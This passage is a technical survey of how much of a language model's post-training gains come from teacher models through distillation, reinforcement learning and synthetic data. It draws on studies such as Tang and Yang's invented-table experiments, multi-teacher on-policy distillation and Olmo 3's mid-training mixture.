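In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each of the student's K answers to a problem receives a reward r of 1 or 0. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s

where r̄ is the average reward of the K answers and s their standard deviation. Leaving out some safeguards against large steps, the loss is

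L_RL = −(1/K) Σ_i A_i log π_S(y_i | x)

If 8 of 32 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Woodward and colleagues note that the part for correct answers has the same form as the SFT loss, but uses the student's own correct answers in place of an expert's solution. The formula doesn't include a teacher, but a teacher may have written the problem x or assigned the reward r.

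In their study, for example, the researchers had Google's Gemini models write problems because quantum field theory has few with automatically checkable answers. Each problem came with a reference solution and test inputs. The student had to express its result as a short Python function, and a program compared the function's outputs with the reference solution's. OpenAI's GPT-5 then attempted every problem that passed quality control, and the researchers discarded those it failed to solve. Of 1,452 easy problems, 1,106 remained.

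They took a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on about 1,000 of the easy problems. Its average success rate rose from 39.4% to 54.1% on new easy problems and from 26.7% to 43.2% on medium ones. It also gained 5.7 percentage points on TPBench, a private set of theoretical physics problems written by people, so the model learned more than the patterns in Gemini's questions.

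Woodward and colleagues describe this as an indirect form of distillation. They write that what the student can learn from the problems is "bounded by the teacher model's physics ability". They argue that SFT passes on both the teacher's knowledge and its reasoning style, while reinforcement learning passes on knowledge and leaves the student to work out its own reasoning.

The bound is convincing for this dataset, because the GPT-5 filter removed every problem that GPT-5 could not solve, but it is doubtful as a general rule. A model can construct a hard problem backwards from a known answer, and a student graded only on the final number can find a better solution than the teacher's. The researchers argued for the bound but did not test it, since they trained only on problems that models had written.

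Gemini also attached notes about conventions to its problems, such as which sign to use for time and space, and some of these notes unintentionally gave away much of the solution. The researchers noticed this only after the reinforcement learning run. When they corrected the notes in the test problems, the score fell from about 60% to 54%.

A teacher can act as judge when no program can check the answer, as Qwen3.5-397B did in the CL-bench experiment. Distilled RL, a method from Wang and colleagues, puts the teacher's probabilities in the reward signal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token of a successful answer the same credit. Distilled RL divides the teacher's probability for each token by the student's, limits extreme values, and then rescales the ratios so that their geometric mean over the answer is 1. If an answer had only two tokens, with ratios of 4 and 1, their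 weights would be 2 and 0.5. Failed answers keep the ordinary penalty, because weighting it by these ratios would teach the student to avoid tokens that the teacher prefers.

With this method, the average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 46.3 to 59.0, about 3 points more than with on-policy distillation. The student generated every answer and a program checked the results, as in any other reinforcement learning run, but a model twice its size determined which parts of the correct answers were reinforced. In all these cases the gain appears under the heading "reinforcement learning", the one readers are least likely to associate with a teacher.

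### Specialists trained from the student's own checkpoint

A developer can train its own teachers. Reinforcement learning on several subjects at once often makes a model better at one and worse at another, so some developers train a separate specialist for each subject and then distil all of them into a single model. Ma and colleagues at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

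They began with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and fine-tuned it on a broad set of examples. They made three copies of the resulting checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and trained one with reinforcement learning in mathematics, one in instruction following and one in software engineering. They then trained the fine-tuned checkpoint itself by on-policy distillation, in which the specialist for each problem's subject scored the model's attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. IFBench and IFEval test whether a model follows precise instructions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix faults in real software.

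| Test | Shared checkpoint | Specialist for that subject | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| IFBench | 42.7 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| IFEval | 84.2 | 95.5 | 93.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 |

On average, the merged student obtained 94% of the specialists' gains. In a list of its training stages, its rise from 35.8 to 50.4 on SWE-bench Verified appears under distillation. Reinforcement learning with rewards never changed the merged student's parameters, but the ability to fix the additional bugs behind that rise arose in a reinforcement learning run on a copy of the same model.

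Without distillation, the student would have stayed at 35.8. It would also have stayed there without the specialist's reinforcement learning, because teacher and student would have been identical and every advantage log π_T − log π_S would have been zero. The whole 14.6-point gain therefore depended on each stage, but only the reinforcement learning could have been the origin of the ability.

The number of attempts in the final stage is just as misleading. Each specialist learned from about 150,000 to 175,000 attempts. The student matched the specialists after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and about 30,000 in software engineering. Counting only the final stage would understate the attempts needed to obtain the ability by a factor of five to seven.

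Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, such a gain counts as part of post-training, but it could still be elicitation. Testing this would require many samples per problem from the shared checkpoint, and Ma and colleagues report average success rates, not pass@k. The checkpoint had also been fine-tuned on examples from outside teachers. Those for instruction following came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and those for software engineering came from other open models.

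Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with a stronger outside teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6, below where it had started. With a variant of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4. The reverse KL per token between student and teacher was about 0.19 at the start, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. When this gap is large, the teacher mostly assigns low probability to what the student writes without moving it toward anything better. This kind of distillation therefore works best when the teacher is closely related to the student.

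The practice is now common among developers of large models. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as examples. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialists, and its last stage trains only on the distillation loss. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with the automatic checks switched off, so the student gets no reward simply for answering correctly.

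Two variations bear directly on the question of credit. In the first, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) replaces the usual comparison of teacher and student with a comparison of the specialist and the model from which it was made:

A_t = log π_specialist(y_t) − log π_specialist's base(y_t)

If the specialist and its base both give a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the usual advantage is +1.1 and this one is zero. The student receives only what specialist training changed. This comes close to separating, token by token, what that training added from what the base already had.

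The second variation uses a teacher that adds no new ability. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for subjects without a specialist, so that the student would not forget them. "Teacher" in a training report can therefore mean an outside model, a specialized copy or an earlier checkpoint of the student.

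### Reusing a teacher's attempts

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at problems, which developers usually throw away. When they later distil the finished teacher, they generate new solutions with it. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, tested whether a student could learn from the discarded attempts instead. They trained teachers in mathematics and Python programming with 16 attempts per problem, and saved every attempt with its reward and the probability the teacher had given it.

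Using the attempts naively did not work well. SFT on the correct ones gave worse students than ordinary distillation, since many came from early in training, before the teacher had acquired its later habits. So they divided the problems. For those the teacher had always solved, they used SFT. For those it had sometimes solved, they paired a correct attempt y⁺ with a wrong one y⁻ and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training with the loss

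L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π_S(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_S(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π_ref is the student before this stage, β sets the strength of the training signal, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. From several candidate attempts, the researchers chose those to which the teacher had assigned the highest probability, because the students tended to assign high probability to the same ones.

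On average, students trained this way matched those from ordinary distillation, without the teacher having to write another 76 million tokens. They were trained with SFT and preference training, with no reinforcement learning. But all the examples, including the failures, came from another model's reinforcement learning, and the student's training budget leaves out the compute this used, which can be large. Tiwari and colleagues cite an estimate that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to Olmo 3 32B Think.

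### Where model-written text enters Olmo 3

These routes can be traced through a finished model using the published data of the Olmo 3 family. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture, and the sources marked as synthetic add up to about 58% of it. About 5 percentage points of that come from an older collection that people built by putting existing test questions into templates. Most of the rest comes from language models. The table lists some of the sources and the models that wrote or rewrote them.

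| Mid-training source | Tokens (billions) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages, rewritten | 7.4 | Qwen3 |
| Reddit discussions turned into multiple-choice questions | 5.9 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Reading questions on Wikipedia passages | 3.0 | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct |
| Existing reasoning traces | 1.9 | QwQ |
| Traces for tasks such as checking, backtracking and debugging | 0.8 | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
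| Existing mathematical solutions, edited for clarity | 0.9 | GPT-4.1 |
| Solutions to puzzles that a program can check | 0.2 | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |

When Qwen3 rewrote a web page, much of the mathematics came from the page's human author, whereas o4-mini itself generated the reasoning in its traces for debugging tasks. Reasoning traces of all kinds make up about 8.3 billion tokens, or 8% of the mixture.

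In a short trial, Ettinger and colleagues compared training on web pages alone with training that included a small amount of the new traces from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The traces raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 6.3 to 13.6, and on a programming test from 7.9 to 19.5. In a training report, such gains appear under the base model, so a comparison of the base model with the finished one leaves them out and understates how much of the model's ability came from teachers.

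This also affects Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which the team trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT in between. They removed test questions from its training data so that others could study reinforcement learning cleanly. But they had included the reasoning traces in mid-training partly to prepare the model for this run, so reinforcement learning that starts from a base model may still build on a teacher's outputs.

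The teacher for the long-context stage, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, was weaker than its student. It wrote exercises that require gathering information from throughout a long document. It scored only 0.9 on AIME 2025, where the finished Olmo 3 7B Think scored 64.6, so the student cannot have learned competition mathematics from those exercises.

Olmo 3's SFT stage combines several of these routes. Some of its mathematics prompts come from the dataset of Guha and colleagues, so one language model had written the questions and another had helped select them before any teacher wrote a trace.

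On some tests, much of the gain came later, when the model learned from its own answers. On IFBench, the 32B model scored 37.0 after SFT and 34.4 after preference training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 47.6, and a longer run raised it to 68.1. The teachers' traces had not produced this gain in the earlier stages, although they may have prepared the model for it.

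## What passes from teacher to student: facts, methods or style

A solution written by a stronger teacher model contains facts, a method and a style. A student model trained on it could learn any of these, and each could raise its test score. How much of the gain is due to the teacher depends on what was new to the student.

### From imitating answers to imitating reasoning

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models had really gained ability. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared answers from the imitation model and ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had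 written which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests with definite answers, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and more training data did not help. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and the same may be true of the people who rated LIMA.

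Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Models fine-tuned on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on the test. Such a small set can hardly contain most of the facts in the test, so elicitation probably accounts for much of the gain, meaning that the models learned to state briefly the facts they had already learned in pretraining.

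Results changed once teachers' reasoning traces became training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from R1. The fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or 12 more problems out of 30. The model also gained 12.7 points on a set of olympiad problems and 8.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These tests check the final answer or run the code, so a convincing style alone would not have raised the scores.

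Another experiment by the same group shows that the written-out reasoning mattered. Each trace, this time from QwQ-32B-Preview, contained a long stretch of thinking and a tidy solution with a step-by-step explanation. Training on 4,618 complete traces raised the student's average on four mathematics tests from 54.2 to 66.3. When Li and colleagues deleted the thinking and trained the student on the solutions alone, it averaged 49.5, lower than before training.

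The contrast with 2023 has other causes. The student in 2025 was larger, and it already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics, before it saw any traces. Several of the 2023 tests also depended on knowing facts, while the 2025 tests mostly required long work with a few familiar facts. Researchers have to vary facts and methods separately to find out whether teachers pass on methods more easily.

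### An experiment with invented facts

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used artificial tasks, because nobody can list everything a model has learned from trillions of tokens. Each of their "facts" is a table that assigns a digit to every pair of digits. They filled in the 100 entries at random, so no rule connects them and a model can answer only from memory. Each table combines two four-digit numbers one position at a time. Table 1 combines 1234 and 5678 into 8495, because it assigns 8 to the pair 1 and 5, 4 to the pair 2 and 6, and so on.

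The "skill" is to combine several lookups in the right order. Writing ∘₁ for a lookup in table 1, a chain and a tree with three lookups look like this:

- Chain: ((a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c) ∘₃ d
- Tree: (a ∘₁ b) ∘₃ (c ∘₂ d)

In a chain, each lookup uses the result of the one before it. In a tree, the model must work out a ∘₁ b, set the result aside while it works out c ∘₂ d, and then return to it. Both use the same facts and the same number of steps, and differ only in how the work is organized. The actual problems had seven lookups, which allow 429 different tree shapes.

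Tang and Yang made 25 tables, withheld five, and trained the starting student on the other 20, using single lookups and chains. The version based on Qwen3-4B solved all seven-step chains in the test but only 1.8% of the trees with unfamiliar shapes. They made three teachers by training this student further and kept an unchanged copy as a fourth.

| Teacher | Knows the five withheld tables | Can solve trees |
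|---|---|---|
| Control teacher (unchanged copy) | No | No |
| Fact teacher | Yes | No |
| Tree teacher | No | Yes |
| Combined teacher | Yes | Yes |

The two teachers' skills barely overlapped. With Qwen3-4B, the fact teacher answered every question about the withheld tables but solved only 0.6% of the unfamiliar trees. The tree teacher solved all of the trees but answered none of the questions about the tables.

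Tang and Yang then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the starting student, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL. They repeated the experiment with four models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo3-7B.

Students of the tree teacher solved an average of 79.10% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in their training or the teacher's, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. The tree teacher's students could not have memorized these shapes, so they had learned a general way of working through trees.

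Facts passed much less well. Students of the fact teacher correctly answered 13.12% of questions about a single withheld table, compared with 0.03% for the control. On chains that used withheld tables at every step, they scored 0.54%. Allowing 32 attempts per question raised the scores only to 15.74% on single lookups and 2.58% on chains, compared with 88.11% on unseen trees. Students of the combined teacher showed the same pattern.

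The scoring makes the failure look more complete than it was, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. The student based on Qwen3-4B answered 10.95% of the single questions correctly. If it knew a fixed share of the table entries, that share would be the fourth root of 0.1095, or about 58%, whereas guessing would get 10% of the digits right. In one example that Tang and Yang print, the student writes 0135 instead of 8135. This student had probably learned a good part of the tables, but not enough to answer reliably. A seven-step chain needs 28 correct digits, which explains why the score on those chains is close to zero.

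### Why the loss decides whether facts pass

The weak transfer of facts comes mainly from the loss. Reverse KL hardly pushes a student towards tokens it almost never writes, and the correct digit from a table the student doesn't know is often one of these. Forward KL does push the student towards such tokens. The table here shows the results when Tang and Yang changed only the loss. In every run, a student based on Qwen3-4B wrote its own answers. ToDi is an existing method that mixes the two losses differently for each token.

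| Loss | Withheld facts, after the fact teacher (%) | Unseen trees, after the tree teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Reverse KL | 10.9 | 76.8 |
| Forward KL | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| ToDi | 64.3 | 86.4 |

With Gemma-2-2B, forward KL raised the score on withheld facts from 32.95% to 94.10%. Scores on facts were almost the same whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. For trees, training on the student's own text worked somewhat better and made correct solutions more probable in both models tested.

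Tang and Yang's title is therefore too general if read as a claim about all distillation. It applies to reverse KL, the usual loss in on-policy distillation. Most of the distilled models described earlier, including OpenThinker3-7B and Phi-4-Mini, learned from a teacher's written solutions by SFT. This training can transfer facts as well as methods, so a gain from it could include both.

The experiment also weakens one argument that reasoning traces supply no new facts. Li and colleagues found that their student improved about as much with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (less than 5% of the total in their case), as with full fine-tuning. Earlier work had found LoRA poor at teaching facts, so they suggested that learning to reason from traces may not require much new knowledge. But Tang and Yang's teacher models memorized all 500 entries of the withheld tables when trained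 with LoRA, so a few thousand traces could teach a student a useful set of facts through LoRA too.

Tang and Yang used one random seed per condition, although the pattern held in four models from three families. They found that training on facts and training on trees changed the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, and concluded that the two use different parts of the network. This is suggestive, but any two unrelated changes to millions of parameters are usually close to perpendicular.

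### What the control teacher rules out

Scores before and after distillation could not show whether the student improved because of what the tree teacher had learned or because it practised on tree questions, got used to their notation or trained for longer. The control teacher's students received the same questions for the same number of steps, from a teacher with no abilities they lacked. They stayed at 0.72% on trees, so the difference of 78.4 percentage points between the two groups of students depends on what the tree teacher learned in its additional training. For single facts, the difference is 13.1 points.

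Elicitation probably doesn't explain the gain on trees. Before distillation, the student based on Qwen3-4B solved only 1.45% of trees with the shapes later used for distillation, even with 32 attempts at each. Experiments with real benchmarks are much less clear on this point, because the student can often solve some of the problems before distillation.

The comparison leaves open whether the student needed a teacher or could have learned to solve trees from another signal, such as an automatic check of the final answer. The control teacher is identical to the student at the start, so training has almost nothing to correct. In Qwen3-4B, the control changed the parameters only about a quarter as much as the tree teacher did. Tang and Yang cite work by Ding and Zhang in which a student matched the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher, through training that only discouraged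 the student's own least probable tokens.

Tang and Yang also tried real benchmarks. They used a version of Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on general instructions, 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, and 201 competition mathematics problems. The fact teacher had trained on the 809 questions and answered 84.55% of them correctly. Distillation from it did not improve the student's factual recall, which was 11.25% before and 9.64% after. Distillation from a mathematics teacher that scored 43.78% raised the student's score from 17.41% to 23.88%.

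These results agree with those from the tables and trees, but they are much less certain. A gain of 6.47 points is 13 problems out of 201. There was no control teacher, though the fact teacher can partly serve as one because it was worse at mathematics than the student. The fact teacher's student solved four more mathematics problems than before. The difference between the two students is therefore nine problems, too few for a firm estimate of what the mathematics teacher supplied.

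A teacher can also be much stronger than its student and still add nothing. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, fine-tuned a 70B Llama model on 939,000 instructions with example answers, then used it to teach an 8B model on the same examples. The teacher averaged 66.4 on five tests. The student averaged 51.5 with the teacher and 51.6 after SFT on the examples alone. With only 10,000 examples, a teacher raised students' scores by up to 5 points.

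Liu and colleagues then used a different 70B teacher, Llama 3.3 Instruct, which had gone through broader post-training. With the full set of examples, the student's average rose by about 4 points. They conclude that distillation helps when the teacher has knowledge the student cannot easily get from the data. They explain the first teacher's result by saying that the student had already learned most of that teacher's knowledge from the shared examples. This is hard to accept in full, because the first teacher still scored 15 points higher than the student. Its lead probably came from its size and pretraining, and little of that advantage reached the student through the teacher's probabilities on the training prompts.

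Compared with SFT on the same data, one teacher therefore added about zero points and the other added 4, although both teachers were 70B models and the student was the same.

### How much of the gain is format

Some gains need very little from the teacher. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions for each of five mathematics tests, and its average score rose from 37.76 to 64.04. Five runs with different sets of ten solutions gave nearly the same results. Ten solutions cannot teach much mathematics, so Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to format, meaning the step-by-step layout of a solution.

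They then damaged the ten solutions in various ways. Training on solutions with wrong answers still gave an average score of 62.58. Shuffled steps gave 52.36 and garbled characters 51.62. With correct final answers but no steps, the average fell to 8.3, far below the untrained model's score. The student had to learn to write out its working, and incorrect working was almost as effective as correct working. Putting two worked examples in the prompt, without any training, instead lowered the scores on most tests.

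Whether ten examples are enough depends on the base model. The next table uses Yang and colleagues' averages over six mathematics tests. The last column is the gain from ten examples divided by the gap between the base model and its developer's post-trained version.

| Base model | Before | After ten examples | Developer's post-trained version | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 86% |
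| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 | 1% |

Ten examples can elicit most of the apparent benefit of full post-training in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but almost none of it in DeepSeek-Math-7B. A percentage measured on one base model therefore doesn't show how much post-training or a teacher contributes in general. Differences in pretraining and mid-training may explain part of this gap. If a base model has already trained on many model-written solutions, as Olmo 3 had, ten examples may be enough to elicit what it learned from them. Part of the credit then belongs to the teachers that wrote those solutions.

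More examples of the same kind did not help Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average on four of the tests was 65.3 with ten examples from each source and at most 64.2 with larger sets of up to 2,500. This limit is specific to the teacher, the post-trained version of the same 7B model. Ten examples from R1 worked less well, perhaps because its long solutions are harder to imitate from so few. But thousands of R1 traces produced the large gains that Li and colleagues report.

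Li and colleagues also damaged either the content or the order of the steps in their training traces to see which features the student needed. The table shows the student's average score on the four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 54.2 |
| Complete and correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
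| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Traces with wrong answers preserved 8.9 of the 12.1 points gained, but traces with shuffled steps preserved only 1.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect.

The result for digits is weaker evidence for this than it seems. When 70% of the digits are replaced by random ones, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random digit is right once in ten, and each of the other digits appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these proportions would still give the correct digit the highest probability. When all the digits are random, the correct one is no more likely than the others, and the student's score drops to 2.7. The student could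 therefore tolerate a lot of noise, but it still needed some correct content. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many correct steps.

The effect of order is more informative. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell slightly, to 53.5. It had picked up the style of a reasoning model without scoring any better. It needed to see which step follows from which, where an attempt fails and what to try next. This seems more accurately called a method than a format, and it is close to the skill in Tang and Yang's trees, where the student must know which intermediate result to use and when.

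Neither study shows how much of the method was new to the student, because neither compared the teacher's solutions with an equal number of the student's own best ones.

### Students that do better than their teachers

Some students score higher than their teachers on the same test, so distillation must do more than copy the teacher's ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved on-policy distillation in *Ask to Distill* by training a copy of the student to write the practice questions. A question earned a high reward if the teacher's and student's next-token predictions differed but the teacher's most likely tokens were still plausible under the student's predictions. The method didn't need reference answers.

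The student, Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.6% to 35.9% on LiveCodeBench. Its teacher, a later version of the same model, scored 33.7%. The student's 2.2-point lead is small for a test of 342 problems, and it did not extend to the other tests. Across six programming benchmarks, the student averaged 39.6 and the teacher 41.8.

A student can therefore score higher than its teacher. The teacher only has to correct single tokens, which it can do without being able to solve the whole problem. The student combines these corrections with what it can already do. If it outscores the teacher, the extra points may still depend on the teacher.

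The choice of questions also affects how much the student gains. With ordinary programming questions and the same teacher, the student reached 31.0%, a gain of 9.4 points. The specially written questions added another 4.9 points. Sun and colleagues ran no version without a teacher, so the total gain of 14.3 points is an upper limit on the teacher's share. Some of it could be elicitation, especially because they ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. The model can reason at length with the mode on, so its parameters already contained abilities that the starting score did not reflect.

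In another test, Sun and colleagues distilled a 7B student using only mathematics questions and then gave it programming problems. Its average on three programming tests rose from 47.0 to 52.4, close to the teacher's 52.7. The student could have learned few facts about programming from mathematics questions, so general habits of working probably account for most of the gain, whether those habits were new to the student or it only began to use them more regularly.

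Again, a better teacher did not guarantee a better student. The teacher the same size as the student averaged 41.8 on the programming tests, and its student averaged 39.6. A 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 50.0, but its student averaged only 35.7. The gap between teacher and student is therefore a poor measure of how much the student learns from the teacher.

### Weak models that improve a stronger one

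Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, went further and used only models that were smaller than the student. They did not ask the student to imitate any of them. At each token, they took the difference between a better and a worse small model and added it to the student's own starting model:

z_teacher = z_student's start + α(z_better − z_worse)

Here z stands for the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. Suppose α is 1 and the student gives the right token a probability of 20%, while the better small model gives it 40% and the worse one 10%. All three models give the remaining probability to a single wrong token. The right token's odds are 2 to 3 in the better small model and 1 to 9 in the worse one, so the formula multiplies the student's odds by 6. The combined teacher gives the right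 token 60%, more than any of the three models.

The student was Qwen3-8B, again with its reasoning mode switched off. The table gives average scores on four sets of competition mathematics.

| Better small model | Its score | Worse small model | Its score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.9 | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | Qwen3-4B | 14.9 | 17.0 | 51.8 |

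In the first row, the student gained 6.0 points even though both small models were worse than it on average. The 4B model may have been better on particular problems, but most of the gain is probably elicitation. The small models provided information about the direction in which answers improve, and the student already had the ability to follow it. Comparing teacher and student scores before and after training would give the teachers no credit, although the gain depended on them.

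The second row shows that the student's gain depends heavily on what the better model had learned. Reinforcement learning had turned the small 4B model into a specialist that scored 48.8 in mathematics, far above the student. Direct on-policy distillation from the specialist brought the student to 46.5. With the combined teacher, the student reached 51.8, about 3 points above the specialist. The student gained 28.8 points more with this pair than with the pair that differed only in size.

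The specialist's reinforcement learning therefore contributed a lot, even though it took place in a model half the student's size. It is less clear whether the student learned new methods or began to use ones it already had. Yu and colleagues do not report how many problems the student could solve with repeated attempts before training, and they did not run reinforcement learning on the 8B model itself. They did find that the difference between the small models gave more weight to tokens for planning and monitoring progress in the specialist pair, and more to tokens for analysis and carrying out the steps in the pair that differed in size. This fits the view that reinforcement learning had mainly changed how the small model organized its work.

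Both rows count as distillation, but they support different conclusions about credit. The 6.0-point gain came from weaker models, so not every gain from distillation should be treated as transfer. A student that overtakes its 4B specialist has not necessarily discovered anything for itself, since it would have gained far less without that specialist's training.

### Losses from another model's style

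Training on a stronger model's text can also make a student worse. Gudibande and colleagues saw factual accuracy fall as they added more ChatGPT conversations. Qwen models have become worse at long mathematics problems after fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The Qwen models' performance on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and their ability to follow simple instructions hardly changed.

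The student probably does worse because it adopts a style of writing in which it reasons badly. A Qwen model learned to solve mathematics problems in its usual style, with formulas and headings. If it starts to write like another model, it loses habits its reasoning depends on. A little further training on the student's own earlier chat answers, which were not chosen for mathematics, usually restored most of the lost performance. So little training could hardly have taught the mathematics again, so the ability was still present but harder to use.

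Yang and colleagues' ten examples, which gave correct answers without showing the working, are an extreme case of the same problem. They taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to skip steps it needed. This doesn't show that the model had forgotten most of its mathematics.

A student's measured gain is the benefit of the teacher's methods minus any loss from the teacher's unfamiliar style. Suppose the methods raise the student's score by 10 points and the style lowers it by 6. The score after SFT rises by only 4, which understates what the teacher supplied. If reinforcement learning later helps the student reason well in the new style, the missing 6 points appear then, although the methods behind them came from the teacher.

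## Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model

Researchers often compare distillation with reinforcement learning by applying each to the same base model and seeing which scores higher. Li and Liu's objection applies to these comparisons, because only the distilled student gets information from a stronger model. Much the same problem arose with chat models before reasoning traces became common training data.

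### An early case of misplaced credit

By 2023, developers of open chat models often followed SFT with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model rather than a person judges which of two answers is better. The feedback stage brought large improvements, but *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that these could be explained by the use of a stronger model in that stage rather than by reinforcement learning itself. GPT-3.5 had written many of the answers in popular SFT datasets, while the stronger GPT-4 acted as the judge.

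Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4, with the same prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the usual procedure, they trained a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the trained model. They then trained the model further on these choices with DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning. In the simpler procedure, GPT-4 answered every prompt, and they trained the base model on those answers with SFT alone. The base models included versions of Llama, Mistral and Yi. They tested the finished models by having GPT-4 compare their answers to 805 new prompts with those of DaVinci003.

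After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, and only Llama 7B gained much less. But for every base model, SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did at least as well as those two steps combined. The same was true with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and gave the feedback, the feedback did not significantly improve the model. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the gains from reinforcement learning were "virtually entirely due to" the use of a weaker model for SFT.

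GPT-4 improved the student in both procedures. In the usual one, its influence began only with the feedback stage, so that stage received the credit. The test may favour SFT on GPT-4's answers, because GPT-4 also judged the test and could be biased towards answers like its own. The feedback procedure had a similar advantage, though, because it trained the student on choices GPT-4 made with the same instructions it used in the test. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending the result to human feedback, because people may find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

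### Tests by DeepSeek and the Qwen group

In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek tried both methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after a long run of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after SFT on R1's traces instead. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the more efficient way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

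R1 itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, on a base model about 21 times as large. The 25.6-point difference therefore reflects what reinforcement learning achieved in that larger model, and is not evidence that SFT is better at discovering how to solve such problems.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both runs started from an 8B model that had already learned from teachers' written answers.

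| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

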